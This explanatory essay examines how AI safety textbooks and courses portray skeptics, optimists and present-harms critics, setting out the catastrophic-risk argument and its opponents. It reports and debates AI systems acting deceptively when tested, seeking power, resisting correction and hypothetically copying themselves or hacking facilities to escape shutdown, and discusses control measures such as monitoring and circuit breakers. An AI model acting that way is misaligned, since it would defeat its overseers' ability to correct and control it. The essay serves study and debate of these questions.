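# How AI safety textbooks and courses present skeptics, optimists and present-harms critics

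## The courses, the claim they teach and the people who dispute it

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how developers and governments can prevent it. Over the past five years or so, people in the field have produced textbooks, recorded lectures and reading courses for newcomers. Most of these center on the claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that the chance is large enough to justify serious work on it now. Many informed people reject that claim, and others accept parts of it but give the risk less priority than its supporters do. Course writers have to decide whether to leave out these people's views, summarize them or assign their own writing.

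### The materials and who pays for them

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. His *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (CRC Press, 2025) is a printed textbook of more than 500 pages for advanced undergraduates and postgraduates, with a free electronic edition. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) announced the book and a free online course to go with it, with nine weeks of small-group discussion followed by four weeks in which students work on their own projects.

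Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024) instead wrote an open online textbook, *AI Safety Atlas*. They work at the French Center for AI Safety, and Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, funded them. According to an appeal on Manifund, a site where projects look for donors, they wrote the textbook because existing courses relied on a patchwork of links to blog posts and papers that were uneven in depth and style, and beginners had trouble following them.

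Discussion courses usually assign a patchwork like this, which students read at home and then meet to discuss. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, for example, takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. In each of its five units, a student spends three hours reading and writing, then two hours in a video meeting with about eight others and a facilitator from the field. The course is free to students because donors fund it. Good Ventures, a foundation that gives on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, lists a three-year grant to BlueDot of $25,649,888, equal to more than a third of the $71 million that BlueDot Impact's *About us* gives as its total funding.

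Universities also teach the subject, normally out of their regular teaching budgets. Fazl Barez's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) was a five-day course at Oxford in October 2025, with guest lectures by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and by researchers from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Google DeepMind also has its own set of short recorded talks by its safety researchers, with exercises, lasting about 75 minutes in all.

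A fairly small circle of people and funders is behind these courses. Open Philanthropy has funded both the *Atlas* and BlueDot. Bengio, who lectured on the Oxford course, and David Krueger, a guest tutor on it, both praise Hendrycks's textbook in its opening pages. These ties don't make a course unfair, but they do mean that the people who write, fund and teach the material mostly accept the claim, so an opponent's view usually appears only when someone who disagrees with it chooses to include it.

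### The claim, step by step

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a whole society or worse. It includes existential risk, the chance of harm from which humanity could not recover. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across nearly all mental work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and a misaligned system pursues something else.

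The literature uses these terms more loosely. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, complain that writers on both sides use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. They restrict existential risk to human extinction, while Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, also count near-extinction and the loss of humanity's ability to make meaningful choices. A student who reads both papers could easily mistake this difference in definition for a disagreement about probability.

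Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce the argument for catastrophe to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Opponents mostly object to some part of the second premise, so dividing the argument into a few more premises shows more clearly where they disagree.

1. Capability: developers will probably build AI systems that match or beat people at the work that brings power, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion.
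2. Misalignment: some of these systems may have goals that differ from what people intended.
3. Oversight: people may fail to notice, or may notice and fail to stop the system.
4. Misuse: people may deliberately use capable systems to do enormous harm, even if the systems are perfectly obedient.

Misalignment can arise from ordinary training, though the premise sounds like science fiction to many newcomers. Developers train a system on examples and feedback, and it can learn something that fits all of the training but is still wrong. Researchers once trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, always with the coin in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Supporters of the claim add that almost any goal gives a system reason to keep running and to gather resources, since it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. A capable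 system with a slightly wrong goal might therefore resist correction. Oversight is harder because current models often recognize that they are in a test, so good behavior in the test is weaker evidence than it looks.

Misuse does not depend on any of this. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers used an AI system designed to find medicines to generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than known agents.

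The best-known careful version of the misalignment route is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). An appendix to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) summarizes its steps as follows. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. Some of them pursue goals consistently over long periods and know whether they are in training or in use. Some acquire goals that match the intended ones during training but differ from them afterwards. Some then seek power, and humanity permanently loses its own, which amounts to an existential catastrophe.

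Carlsmith attaches a probability to each step, which turns the argument into a multiplication. On the shorter chain above it would run:

P(catastrophe through misalignment) = P(capability) × P(misalignment, given capability) × P(oversight fails, given both)

If every factor has an illustrative probability of 0.8, their product is about 0.51. Someone who keeps 0.8 for capability and oversight but gives misalignment 0.05 gets about 0.03. So two people can agree on most of the argument and still reach very different estimates, and a lecturer who says that an opponent "rejects AI risk" has not told students where the disagreement is. Carlsmith acknowledges that these are subjective probabilities for loosely defined claims, so the results are only rough.

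Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reverse the argument by asking how humanity might survive. Technical obstacles could stall research, or humanity could ban the dangerous systems. Powerful systems could have goals that leave people alone, or people could reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals don't. The two approaches use much the same logic but place the burden of proof differently. Carlsmith has to defend every step in an account of how humanity is destroyed, whereas Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say their version puts the burden on the skeptics. A course can therefore tilt the discussion considerably by choosing one of these framings, even if it quotes everyone accurately.

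Versions of the claim also rest on different assumptions. Swoboda and colleagues include an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system improves itself, becomes better at improving itself, and quickly leaves humans behind. Carlsmith puts less weight on this than many earlier writers did, so refuting it would weaken his version much less than theirs. Opponents can therefore misdescribe the claim they dispute, just as courses can misdescribe opponents.

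Even if all four premises hold, they don't establish that catastrophe should come ahead of AI's other harms when people decide where to put money, laws and careers. That conclusion requires a separate judgment about how large the risk is, how much anyone can do about it, and what else the same effort could achieve. We can call this the priority step, and course materials can easily omit it.

### Who disputes which step

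Skeptics mainly dispute the capability premise. They doubt that AI will become able to cause a catastrophe, or that it will do so soon or by the routes safety writers usually describe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a similar view, that AI is a normal technology. They accept that AI is transformative but expect it to spread slowly and stay controllable, as electricity did, so they also dispute the oversight premise.

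Present-harms critics, many of whom came from fairness research, hold that the harms AI already does deserve priority over speculative catastrophes. They dispute the argument's step about priority, which they can do without denying any of the four premises.

Empirical optimists accept that AI will become very capable, but they see the behavior of current models as evidence that alignment is tractable. They dispute the misalignment premise. Their argument does not address misuse, because an AI system that does exactly what its user wants is still dangerous if the user wants a pathogen.

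One person can fit more than one of these groups. Swoboda and colleagues quote a 2024 newspaper interview with Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute. Mitchell calls the idea of AI destroying humanity very unlikely and speculative, doubts that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values, and says that the whole discussion draws attention away from more important things. The first is a skeptic's argument, the second is close to an optimist's, and the third is a present-harms critic's. A course that presents Mitchell only as a skeptic leaves out the other two.

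Swoboda and colleagues observed in early 2025 that the case for existential risk has long academic treatments, while the case against it appeared mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and blog posts. Course authors who pick readings for rigor alone will therefore pick mostly from one side. One of the paper's writers works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but if anything the observation goes against that writer's interest, because it means the other side has not had a proper academic hearing.

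### Strawman, steelman and false balance

A skeptic might think that AI will keep improving but that hospitals, banks and armies will need decades to hand important decisions to it, which leaves time to find the faults. A lecturer who says skeptics "think machines can never be intelligent" is presenting a strawman, a weaker version of the view than the one this skeptic holds. A steelman is the strongest possible version of the view. To build one, the lecturer might add that factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, then answer the obvious objection that software spreads faster than machinery by pointing out that a bank can put a chatbot on every desk in a month and still not let it approve loans. False balance means giving two views equal room when the evidence strongly favors one, as the lecturer would by giving half the course to a speaker who insists that AI has stopped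 improving.

However, course authors cannot always cite false balance as a reason to leave opponents out. The evidence is lopsided on whether AI has improved, but experts disagree about whether people will lose control of it. Some find the idea implausible and others think it likely enough to plan for, and there is no agreed way to settle the question.

Steelmanning a view can improve it until nobody holds it. Swoboda and colleagues say that they reconstruct plausible lines of thought and do not attribute the full arguments to any particular critic. That is reasonable for philosophers, but a student who reads only the reconstruction has not read the critics themselves. It is therefore useful to include a first-hand source, meaning a text by someone who holds the view, and to make it core reading that every student is expected to read, since few will open an item on an optional list.

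### What depends on it

For many students, one of these courses is their first organized account of the subject. More than 10,000 people have taken BlueDot Impact's courses. In a 2024 appeal to donors, BlueDot said that roughly 100 student groups, including ones at Cambridge, Harvard, Oxford and Stanford, ran their own versions from old copies of the curriculum. These groups can therefore keep teaching a poor summary of an opponent's view after BlueDot has fixed it. The *Atlas* reaches fewer people, though its appeal on Manifund reported more than 400 students at several institutions within six months.

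"First" needs some qualification, because BlueDot addresses *AGI Strategy* to people who have already read some essays and watched some talks, and who doubt that the companies building AGI have a serious plan. These students arrive half persuaded and probably won't look for Narayanan and Kapoor on their own.

Several of the materials also serve to recruit people into AI safety work. BlueDot describes its mission as building a workforce and advertises *AGI Strategy* as a launchpad for a career in AI safety. Open Philanthropy (2024) described the courses it was funding as a way to help people increase the impact of their careers. Grey and colleagues close their overview of the *Atlas* by inviting readers to join the people working on the problem, and Hendrycks directs readers to the book's website for further resources if they want to contribute.

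The recruiting may well work. BlueDot looked up the students who had taken its January 2022 alignment course and found that 18 (5 percent) were working on AI safety when they started the course and 123 (37 percent) were two years later. The figures come from a fundraising document and have no comparison group, and people who sign up for such a course are already inclined to work on AI safety, so nobody can tell how many would have entered the field without it. Still, many students did move into the field after taking the course, and BlueDot helps students find jobs there by sharing their data with employers such as the AI company Anthropic.

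Informed people doubt the central claim of these courses, or how much priority it deserves. That makes the courses different from medical schools, which also recruit people into a field but have no need to assign readings by people who doubt that disease matters. Recruiting is acceptable in both cases, but BlueDot's recent students have included doctors, lawyers and engineers with other useful work to do, and the opponents' arguments bear directly on whether they should change jobs.

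## What skeptics and the normal-technology view argue

A lawyer or engineer who is deciding whether to change jobs should hear the skeptical case from someone who believes it. The fullest version is probably *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They call it a worldview and describe what they consider the median outcome, without giving it a probability. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject the idea that AI is something like a new species with its own future, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic laws or a scientific breakthrough.

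### Why better models change the world slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that people often confuse. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, often with new laws, habits and ways of organizing a company. They accept that invention has been rapid, but say their argument would hold even if it sped up without limit. They argue that AI does good or harm mainly when people deploy it, so the speed of its effects depends on the later stages, which took decades with earlier general-purpose technologies. Factories that reorganized around electric motors also had to change how they hired and trained workers, and the benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's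 first central power station.

Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. The hospital software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, then missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the test data partly contained the answer. Such errors are hard to spot in complex models, and regulators often demand proof that there are none. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior to make decisions about them, such as judging criminal risk. Most still used simple statistical methods that are decades old.

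Practice in the real world is slow too. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, by driving and collecting data, but this took more than two decades because developers could not let the cars crash millions of times. Much of a company's knowledge is also unwritten, so a system may have to learn it separately in each company.

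Narayanan and Kapoor give little weight to headline adoption figures because these don't measure how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, make this easy to miss. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, which rewards recalling legal knowledge. Sorting legal requests by area of law is also easy to grade, because each request has a right answer. Automating the preparation of court filings would change the profession far more, but that task is harder to grade because it has no single right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, in general, the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles the work people are paid to do.

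### Control without superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means an AI system far beyond the best humans at nearly everything. Narayanan and Kapoor find the concept incoherent as people normally use it, though they accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They focus on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that humans lose control of AI only if its capability turns into power. Researchers who expect superintelligence are pessimistic about preventing that, so they work on giving powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining power.

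"AI as Normal Technology" also compares AI with people who have AI tools, and argues that a system working alone is unlikely to be much more capable than such people in most areas. It therefore makes two testable predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

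"AI as Normal Technology" proposes controlling AI mostly through ordinary engineering. Auditors examine a system before its release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring software alerts a person when behavior drifts, and circuit breakers halt operations past a set limit. Under the rule of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires. The paper opposes having a human approve every action, because either the reviewer approves everything without checking or the business loses out to a competitor that skips the step. It predicts that supervising AI will become a growing share of human work, mainly because badly controlled AI is bad for business.

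Narayanan and Kapoor treat catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make them. They reply that a system this literal would fail long before anyone gave it that much responsibility. For example, a robot that shoplifted paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would soon be sent back to the factory.

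Testing works well against clumsy systems but less well against deceptive ones, because a model that recognizes a test can pass it. "AI as Normal Technology" calls deception an engineering problem, and points out that developers can inspect a model's internals and that defenses outside the model would remain in place. That may prove right, but this part of the view depends more than any other on unfinished research. The paper also leaves out military AI, which it says involves secret capabilities and needs its own analysis.

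### Resilience instead of restricted access

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation policies, which limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, for example by requiring licenses to build it or banning the release of models that anyone can download. They argue that enforcement would have to become steadily harsher because the knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling. Restriction would also leave much of society relying on a few models, so a flaw in one would appear everywhere it was used at the same time.

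Proponents of the normal-technology view prefer resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and keep working. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is in marketing or fraud, but email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the fraud. For biological weapons, they would put the defenses where people buy and handle dangerous materials. They sort resilience measures into four groups and think three of them, which include early-warning systems and whistleblower protection, would help however AI develops. They admit that the fourth, which includes the open release of models, could make a superintelligence harder to control, but they still recommend it, cautiously and with a readiness to change course.

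Many readers accepted the essay's economic argument but rejected the rest. The journalist Derek Thompson, for example, agreed that AI was affecting jobs slowly, but thought its risks called for extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, explaining that their arguments about jobs and misuse were separate. The jobs argument depends on slow diffusion, but the misuse argument can't, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organization to adopt AI. It depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how much governments invest in defense. Someone who says "AI spreads slowly, so we have time to deal with terrorists" has therefore misunderstood their view.

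### The reply that self-improvement makes AI abnormal

The most detailed reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself and ends in superintelligence. It disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about that process. It expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, producing systems that can overcome the obstacles in their essay. It argues that slow diffusion offers little protection because AI companies are lightly regulated, are very good at using AI, and already use their own latest models. Once they had a superintelligence, they could use it to get around other people's obstacles too.

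The group thinks Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the most cautious users of AI, when the most aggressive users will determine how fast it spreads. Hospitals may reject sepsis software, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without any institution arranging it. This is a strong argument against relying on committees and procurement rules, though a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision.

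The group sees no reason to place the other limits where Narayanan and Kapoor do. It argues that self-driving cars took two decades because current systems learn inefficiently from data, since teenagers learn to drive in months. It adds that human forecasting has improved several times since the 1980s, and that each time a skeptic could have mistaken the current best for the maximum. The group values control methods while AI is near human level, but it compares later systems to a hostile intelligence service. It thinks control methods won't be enough then, just as better passwords won't protect an agency from spies on its own staff.

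It also rejects the category of speculative risk. Forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too, yet Narayanan and Kapoor do not class it as speculative. In early 2020, people who waited for proof that the new coronavirus would spread worldwide waited too long. The objection shows that speculative risks differ from other risks only in degree, but not that the probability of an AI takeover is high.

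Despite their disagreements, the AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps 75 percent allies, since both sides want transparency rules, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The history of electric motors is not much of a guide if AI improves itself into something that can defeat institutions. Otherwise, most of the other objections would only mean a shorter timetable.

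### The authors' position in late 2026

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organization in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Among other things, it will measure progress toward AI that automates AI research. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but they still think the pace of transformation will depend more on how people and organizations change than on capabilities. They want alignment to be one defense among many, with resilience at the center.

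Kapoor and colleagues now place themselves between two groups. One expects superintelligence to remove every obstacle, while the other treats existing professions and rules as fixed and wants technology to fit around them. In medicine, the first group predicts rapid cures for nearly all diseases, and the second answers that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials take years but want to know whether they could be made faster, so they don't regard slow diffusion as good in itself. This position is in some tension with the original essay, because removing delays may also remove time in which people would have discovered faults.

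They have doubts about AI self-improvement because they see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has advanced fast, and open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, so a course that cites it should check for newer results.

### Grace's gaps, premise by premise

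Other skeptics look for gaps in the usual argument that AI poses an existential risk (x-risk), without offering a worldview of their own. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, examines an argument with three premises: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be disastrous for people, and the systems will be able to take control. Grace does not claim to refute the argument and allows that some of the gaps can probably be filled. For each gap, Grace sketches what the world would look like if the gap mattered, so readers can compare the argument with events.

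The first premise depends on what "pursuing goals" means. A system that always does whatever scores best on one fixed measure has a reason to control everything, since almost anything might improve the score. Commercial pressure may favor systems that pursue goals in a weaker sense. Grace imagines a robot that reliably tidies a house by following a vast number of if-then rules and never looks for strange new ways to do it. Employers often prefer staff like this too. In another of Grace's sketches, demand is mostly for systems that turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. That sketch is now out of date. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves wrote in May 2026 that evidence was mounting that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. But the distinction still matters, because an agent can work for a long time on a piece of software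 without pursuing any goal beyond it.

Grace disputes the second premise, arguing that an AI system's values don't have to match ours exactly. People's values differ from each other's, and they mostly live with that. Catastrophe requires a system's values to be too far from the human values its developers tried to teach it, and nobody knows how far that is. Some writers say human values are fragile, because leaving out a single one, such as our dislike of boredom, would ruin the future. Grace answers that leaving out the nose would ruin a portrait, yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out noses. A system might also care only about the near future, in which case it would gain little from a long plan to seize power. Grace concedes one large exception. If a system understands its situation and fakes the values its trainers want, its real values could be any distance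 from those. Empirical optimists have since used the behavior of current models to develop the hopeful part of this argument.

The third premise is that superhuman systems could overpower humanity. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to fetch a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from the accumulated work of other people. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the century's great mathematicians, worked on it. So a single system somewhat smarter than a person should not be expected to out-invent a society. It would also compete with people who have AI tools, its owners would collect the money it earned, and customers might distrust it. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement.

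This is a good argument against a sudden takeover by one slightly superhuman machine, but it is weaker against many machines. The AI Futures Project expects developers to copy such systems freely and run them at many times the speed of human thought. Grace partly agrees, guessing that AI systems will be better than humans at coordinating and at using humanity's accumulated knowledge.

Supporters of the claim answered quickly. *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) argues that the gaps are either filled by existing work or disappear when the argument is stated slightly differently. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* still finds all three premises likely, but says that rejecting any one of them would change the overall estimate. A teacher could ask students to do the same exercise. AI Impacts has since published a list that pairs arguments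 for AI risk with selected counterarguments. It names Grace among those who have discussed one of the arguments for risk favorably, so a course would be wrong to present Grace simply as an opponent.

### Human frailty and checkpoints

Two shorter arguments come mostly from the press. Swoboda and colleagues have restated them as formal premises in a paper whose peer-reviewed version appeared in *Ethics and Information Technology* in March 2026. They also examine a claim that belongs with the present-harms critics, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

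The Argument from Human Frailty argues that AI endangers humanity only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness in design, malice in use or self-interest in regulation. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the risk. People already have other good reasons to reduce them, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios about AGI or an AI takeover.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that many serious risks would shrink if people were more careful, but they reject the conclusion that takeover research is unnecessary. Separate research groups might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous together. A defender of the argument can call that a human failing too, but then every technological harm counts as one, and the premise is no longer useful for deciding what to do. Finding out which failings matter may itself require studying the extreme scenarios. Human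 limits may also be too hard to overcome in time, and with a superintelligence people might get only one attempt. These objections defeat the conclusion, but they leave open how to divide a limited budget between takeover research and making people more careful, which is the choice most funders face.

Under the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, a superintelligence with bad goals is possible, but people would have several chances to stop it before it could destroy humanity. They would first have to build it, give up control of the energy and chips it needs, automate the whole economy, let it near weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker summed up the first checkpoint as "don't build one." Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, argued in 2016 that people would notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential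 risk, mainly from malicious users.

Swoboda and colleagues distinguish the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence from those that come after. They think the later ones are nearly worthless, because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons facilities and store copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. They consider the earlier checkpoint more promising, but people would have to recognize the danger and agree to stop. New abilities are hard to predict, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

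Their case against the later checkpoints depends heavily on defining a superintelligence as far better than people at nearly everything, including planning and manipulation. It follows fairly easily from that definition that people could not stop one. This is a fair argument against a skeptic who has granted that such a system might exist. But a lecturer who uses it against Narayanan and Kapoor fails to answer them, because they deny that capability has to become power in this way.

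### Which skeptical predictions have held up

Some skeptics have made much weaker arguments, which have held up poorly. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (Trötzmüller, 2022) reports interviews with 22 skeptics from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible and often support AI safety work. Trötzmüller advertised online for members who thought concern about AI safety was overblown. About half had spent 10 to 50 hours on the subject, and 45 percent worked with AI in at least a small part of their jobs. The interviews therefore show the range of what informed skeptics thought, but Trötzmüller did not try to count how common each argument was.

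Several interviewees thought current methods captured statistical patterns but lacked some unknown ingredient of general intelligence. Others thought researchers would have to understand the human brain first. One said a computer would never give a sensible answer to a complex question, such as when AGI might arrive. Another said there was no evidence of AI improving itself. Others made points closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's, for example that companies would always have people check an AI system's solution before using it.

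Dan Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to skepticism, reviews the record since then in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He reports that in 2022, forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. It is no longer reasonable to teach that AI is fancy autocomplete, that its progress has hit a wall, or that there is no evidence of self-improvement. The research organization METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI itself probably caused most of the current acceleration.

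The claim that general intelligence needs a missing ingredient is harder to judge, because the skeptics who make it never said what the ingredient was, so they can still say it is missing. But they also said that progress with existing methods brought general intelligence no nearer, and that has become difficult to believe.

Williams concludes that skeptics can still dispute how fast AI will change the world and by how much, but that their best arguments don't dispute the direction. In May 2026 there was still respectable evidence that the wider economy was changing slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan report that Derek Thompson agreed, because economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. These figures fit a long period of reorganization, although national statistics can't measure what is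 happening inside an AI laboratory.

Reviewers recently rejected the agents' research papers, which also supports the idea of a gap between checkable tasks and open-ended ones. But Kapoor and colleagues call these first results, and writing research papers is only one kind of work.

Both sides can also cite the same figures. METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI can finish, with length defined as the time a task takes skilled people. Since 2024 that length has doubled every three to four months, which suggests very fast progress. But METR counts a length as within reach when a model succeeds half the time, and that success rate is too low for uses such as hospital equipment.

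### What a fair summary must contain

A course that presents the normal-technology view fairly should:

- explain that "normal" includes electricity and the internet, and that the people who hold the view expect AI to transform society;
- separate invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, and locate the slowness in the later stages;
- describe how people would keep control, with real examples such as least privilege and circuit breakers;
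- keep the argument about jobs apart from the argument about misuse;
- give the case for resilience, together with the regulation that Narayanan and Kapoor support;
- mention what they admit, including the exclusion of military AI and the chance that open models would make a superintelligence harder to control;
- use their position of November 2026, in which they take self-improvement seriously;
- give the AI Futures Project's reply and identify self-improvement as the main disagreement.

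For other skeptics, a course should name the premise each one disputes, give the best reply, and tell students whether they are reading the skeptic's own words or a reconstruction.

The most common distortion of Narayanan and Kapoor's view is to read "normal" as "unimportant", followed closely by the claim that they think AI has stopped improving. Even a careful opponent, the AI Futures Project, misstates their view in two places. It says they think people will be too worried about safety to use AI, perhaps for decades, but the passage it quotes is about high-stakes decisions, and their essay accepts that 40 percent of American adults were already using generative AI. It also says they oppose preparing for distant risks, although they recommend early-warning systems and more research on risk. To its credit, it quotes them at length, so readers can catch both errors. The AI Futures Project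 also complains that Narayanan and Kapoor wrongly imply that safety groups want to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone.

Lecturers can also distort skepticism by choosing the skeptic who is easiest to refute. Quoting the interviewee who thought a computer would never answer a nuanced question would mislead students in 2026 about what skeptics believe, even though the opinion was sincere and the quote accurate.

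## What present-harms critics argue

Many researchers who put AI's present harms first are also skeptics, but their case does not depend on skepticism. It reached a wide audience in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published the open letter calling for a six-month pause. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of ever larger language models, and the paper's authors objected. They responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which one of them, Timnit Gebru, founded and runs. They traced the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it, and asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. Fortune (2023) reported that another author, the linguist Emily Bender, said the risks had never been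 about AI being too powerful.

It is easy to reduce these critics to one sentence, that present harms matter more than future ones. They make four claims, and a person can accept some and reject the others:

- AI already does measurable harm, through biased decisions, surveillance, bad working conditions and environmental damage.
- Talk of extinction draws attention and money away from that harm.
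- Such talk serves the companies that build AI.
- Defining "safety" as a technical problem leaves out who holds power.

### The harm AI already does

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) loaded Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service, with public arrest photos and searched them for matches to members of Congress. Of the members it wrongly matched, 40 percent were people of color, a disproportionate share. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in an early version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the ACLU judged Rekognition unsafe for uses such as policing.

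The people who prepare training data can suffer too. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* describes Mophat Okinya, a Kenyan who worked for OpenAI through a contractor. According to a review in Australian Book Review, his contract required him to read 15,000 passages a month about child sexual abuse and other violence, and the work caused acute mental distress. OpenAI needed workers to label these passages so that it could build filters for its users.

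In *Frugal AI*, an interview published before the 2026 AI summit in India, Gebru (2026) argues that general-purpose models can never be safe because nobody has defined their task. Older speech-recognition software made mistakes, but it did not invent whole passages. OpenAI's Whisper, a single large model for transcription and translation, turned a remark about a necklace into a story about a man with a knife who killed people. Doctors use Whisper for patient notes. The example does not fit the argument perfectly, since transcription is a well-defined task, but it does show that a new method can bring a new kind of error into an old job.

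Gebru also describes harm to competitors. When Meta announced a model that translates 200 languages, 55 of them African, potential investors told some small language-technology firms to close.

Gebru works with several groups, including Ghana NLP and Lesan, which covers Ethiopian languages. She wants them to share data and sell their services through one interface. DAIR is building its own small computing cluster for about $400,000 instead of paying almost $2 million a year for cloud services. A summary that mentions only complaints leaves out the alternative these critics propose.

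The Rekognition test produced a figure and Okinya's contract specifies one, but Gebru gives none for the environmental damage, so a course that teaches about that damage needs a separate source with measurements.

Few supporters of the catastrophe claim would deny these harms, and Swoboda and colleagues note that many of them care about both present and future risks. They disagree with the critics about which risks should take priority. Someone who thinks extinction even slightly likely can argue that it should come first because far more lives are at stake. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, asks whose lives that argument counts. In an interview excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says that waiting for a threat that also reaches the most privileged person in the world implies that threats to everyone else don't matter until then. Because her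 objection is about justice, a larger estimate of the number of lives at stake does not answer it.

The critics also disagree about long-term risks. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes these risks seriously and objects only to making AGI the sole focus, while Bender expects that nobody will ever build a superintelligence.

### Who gains from talk of extinction

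According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that a company warning its product might destroy humanity is also advertising how powerful the product is. Bender called such warnings part of a pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, another author of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper (and not the Melanie Mitchell quoted earlier), says that the pause letter's account of AI benefits the supporters of the Future of Life Institute, to which Elon Musk's foundation is a major donor.

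The critics also think that talk of runaway machines excuses the people responsible for AI. *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) is a podcast episode about a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held on extinction risk. In it, guest Nathalie Maréchal compares AI with nuclear weapons, which nobody discusses as if they made decisions, because everyone understands that governments build them and choose whether to use them. Maréchal complains that the panel put the danger in the AI itself and overlooked the people who build, deploy and profit from it. Alex Hanna, the sociologist who hosts the podcast with Bender, adds that the important decisions include which critical systems people connect AI to.

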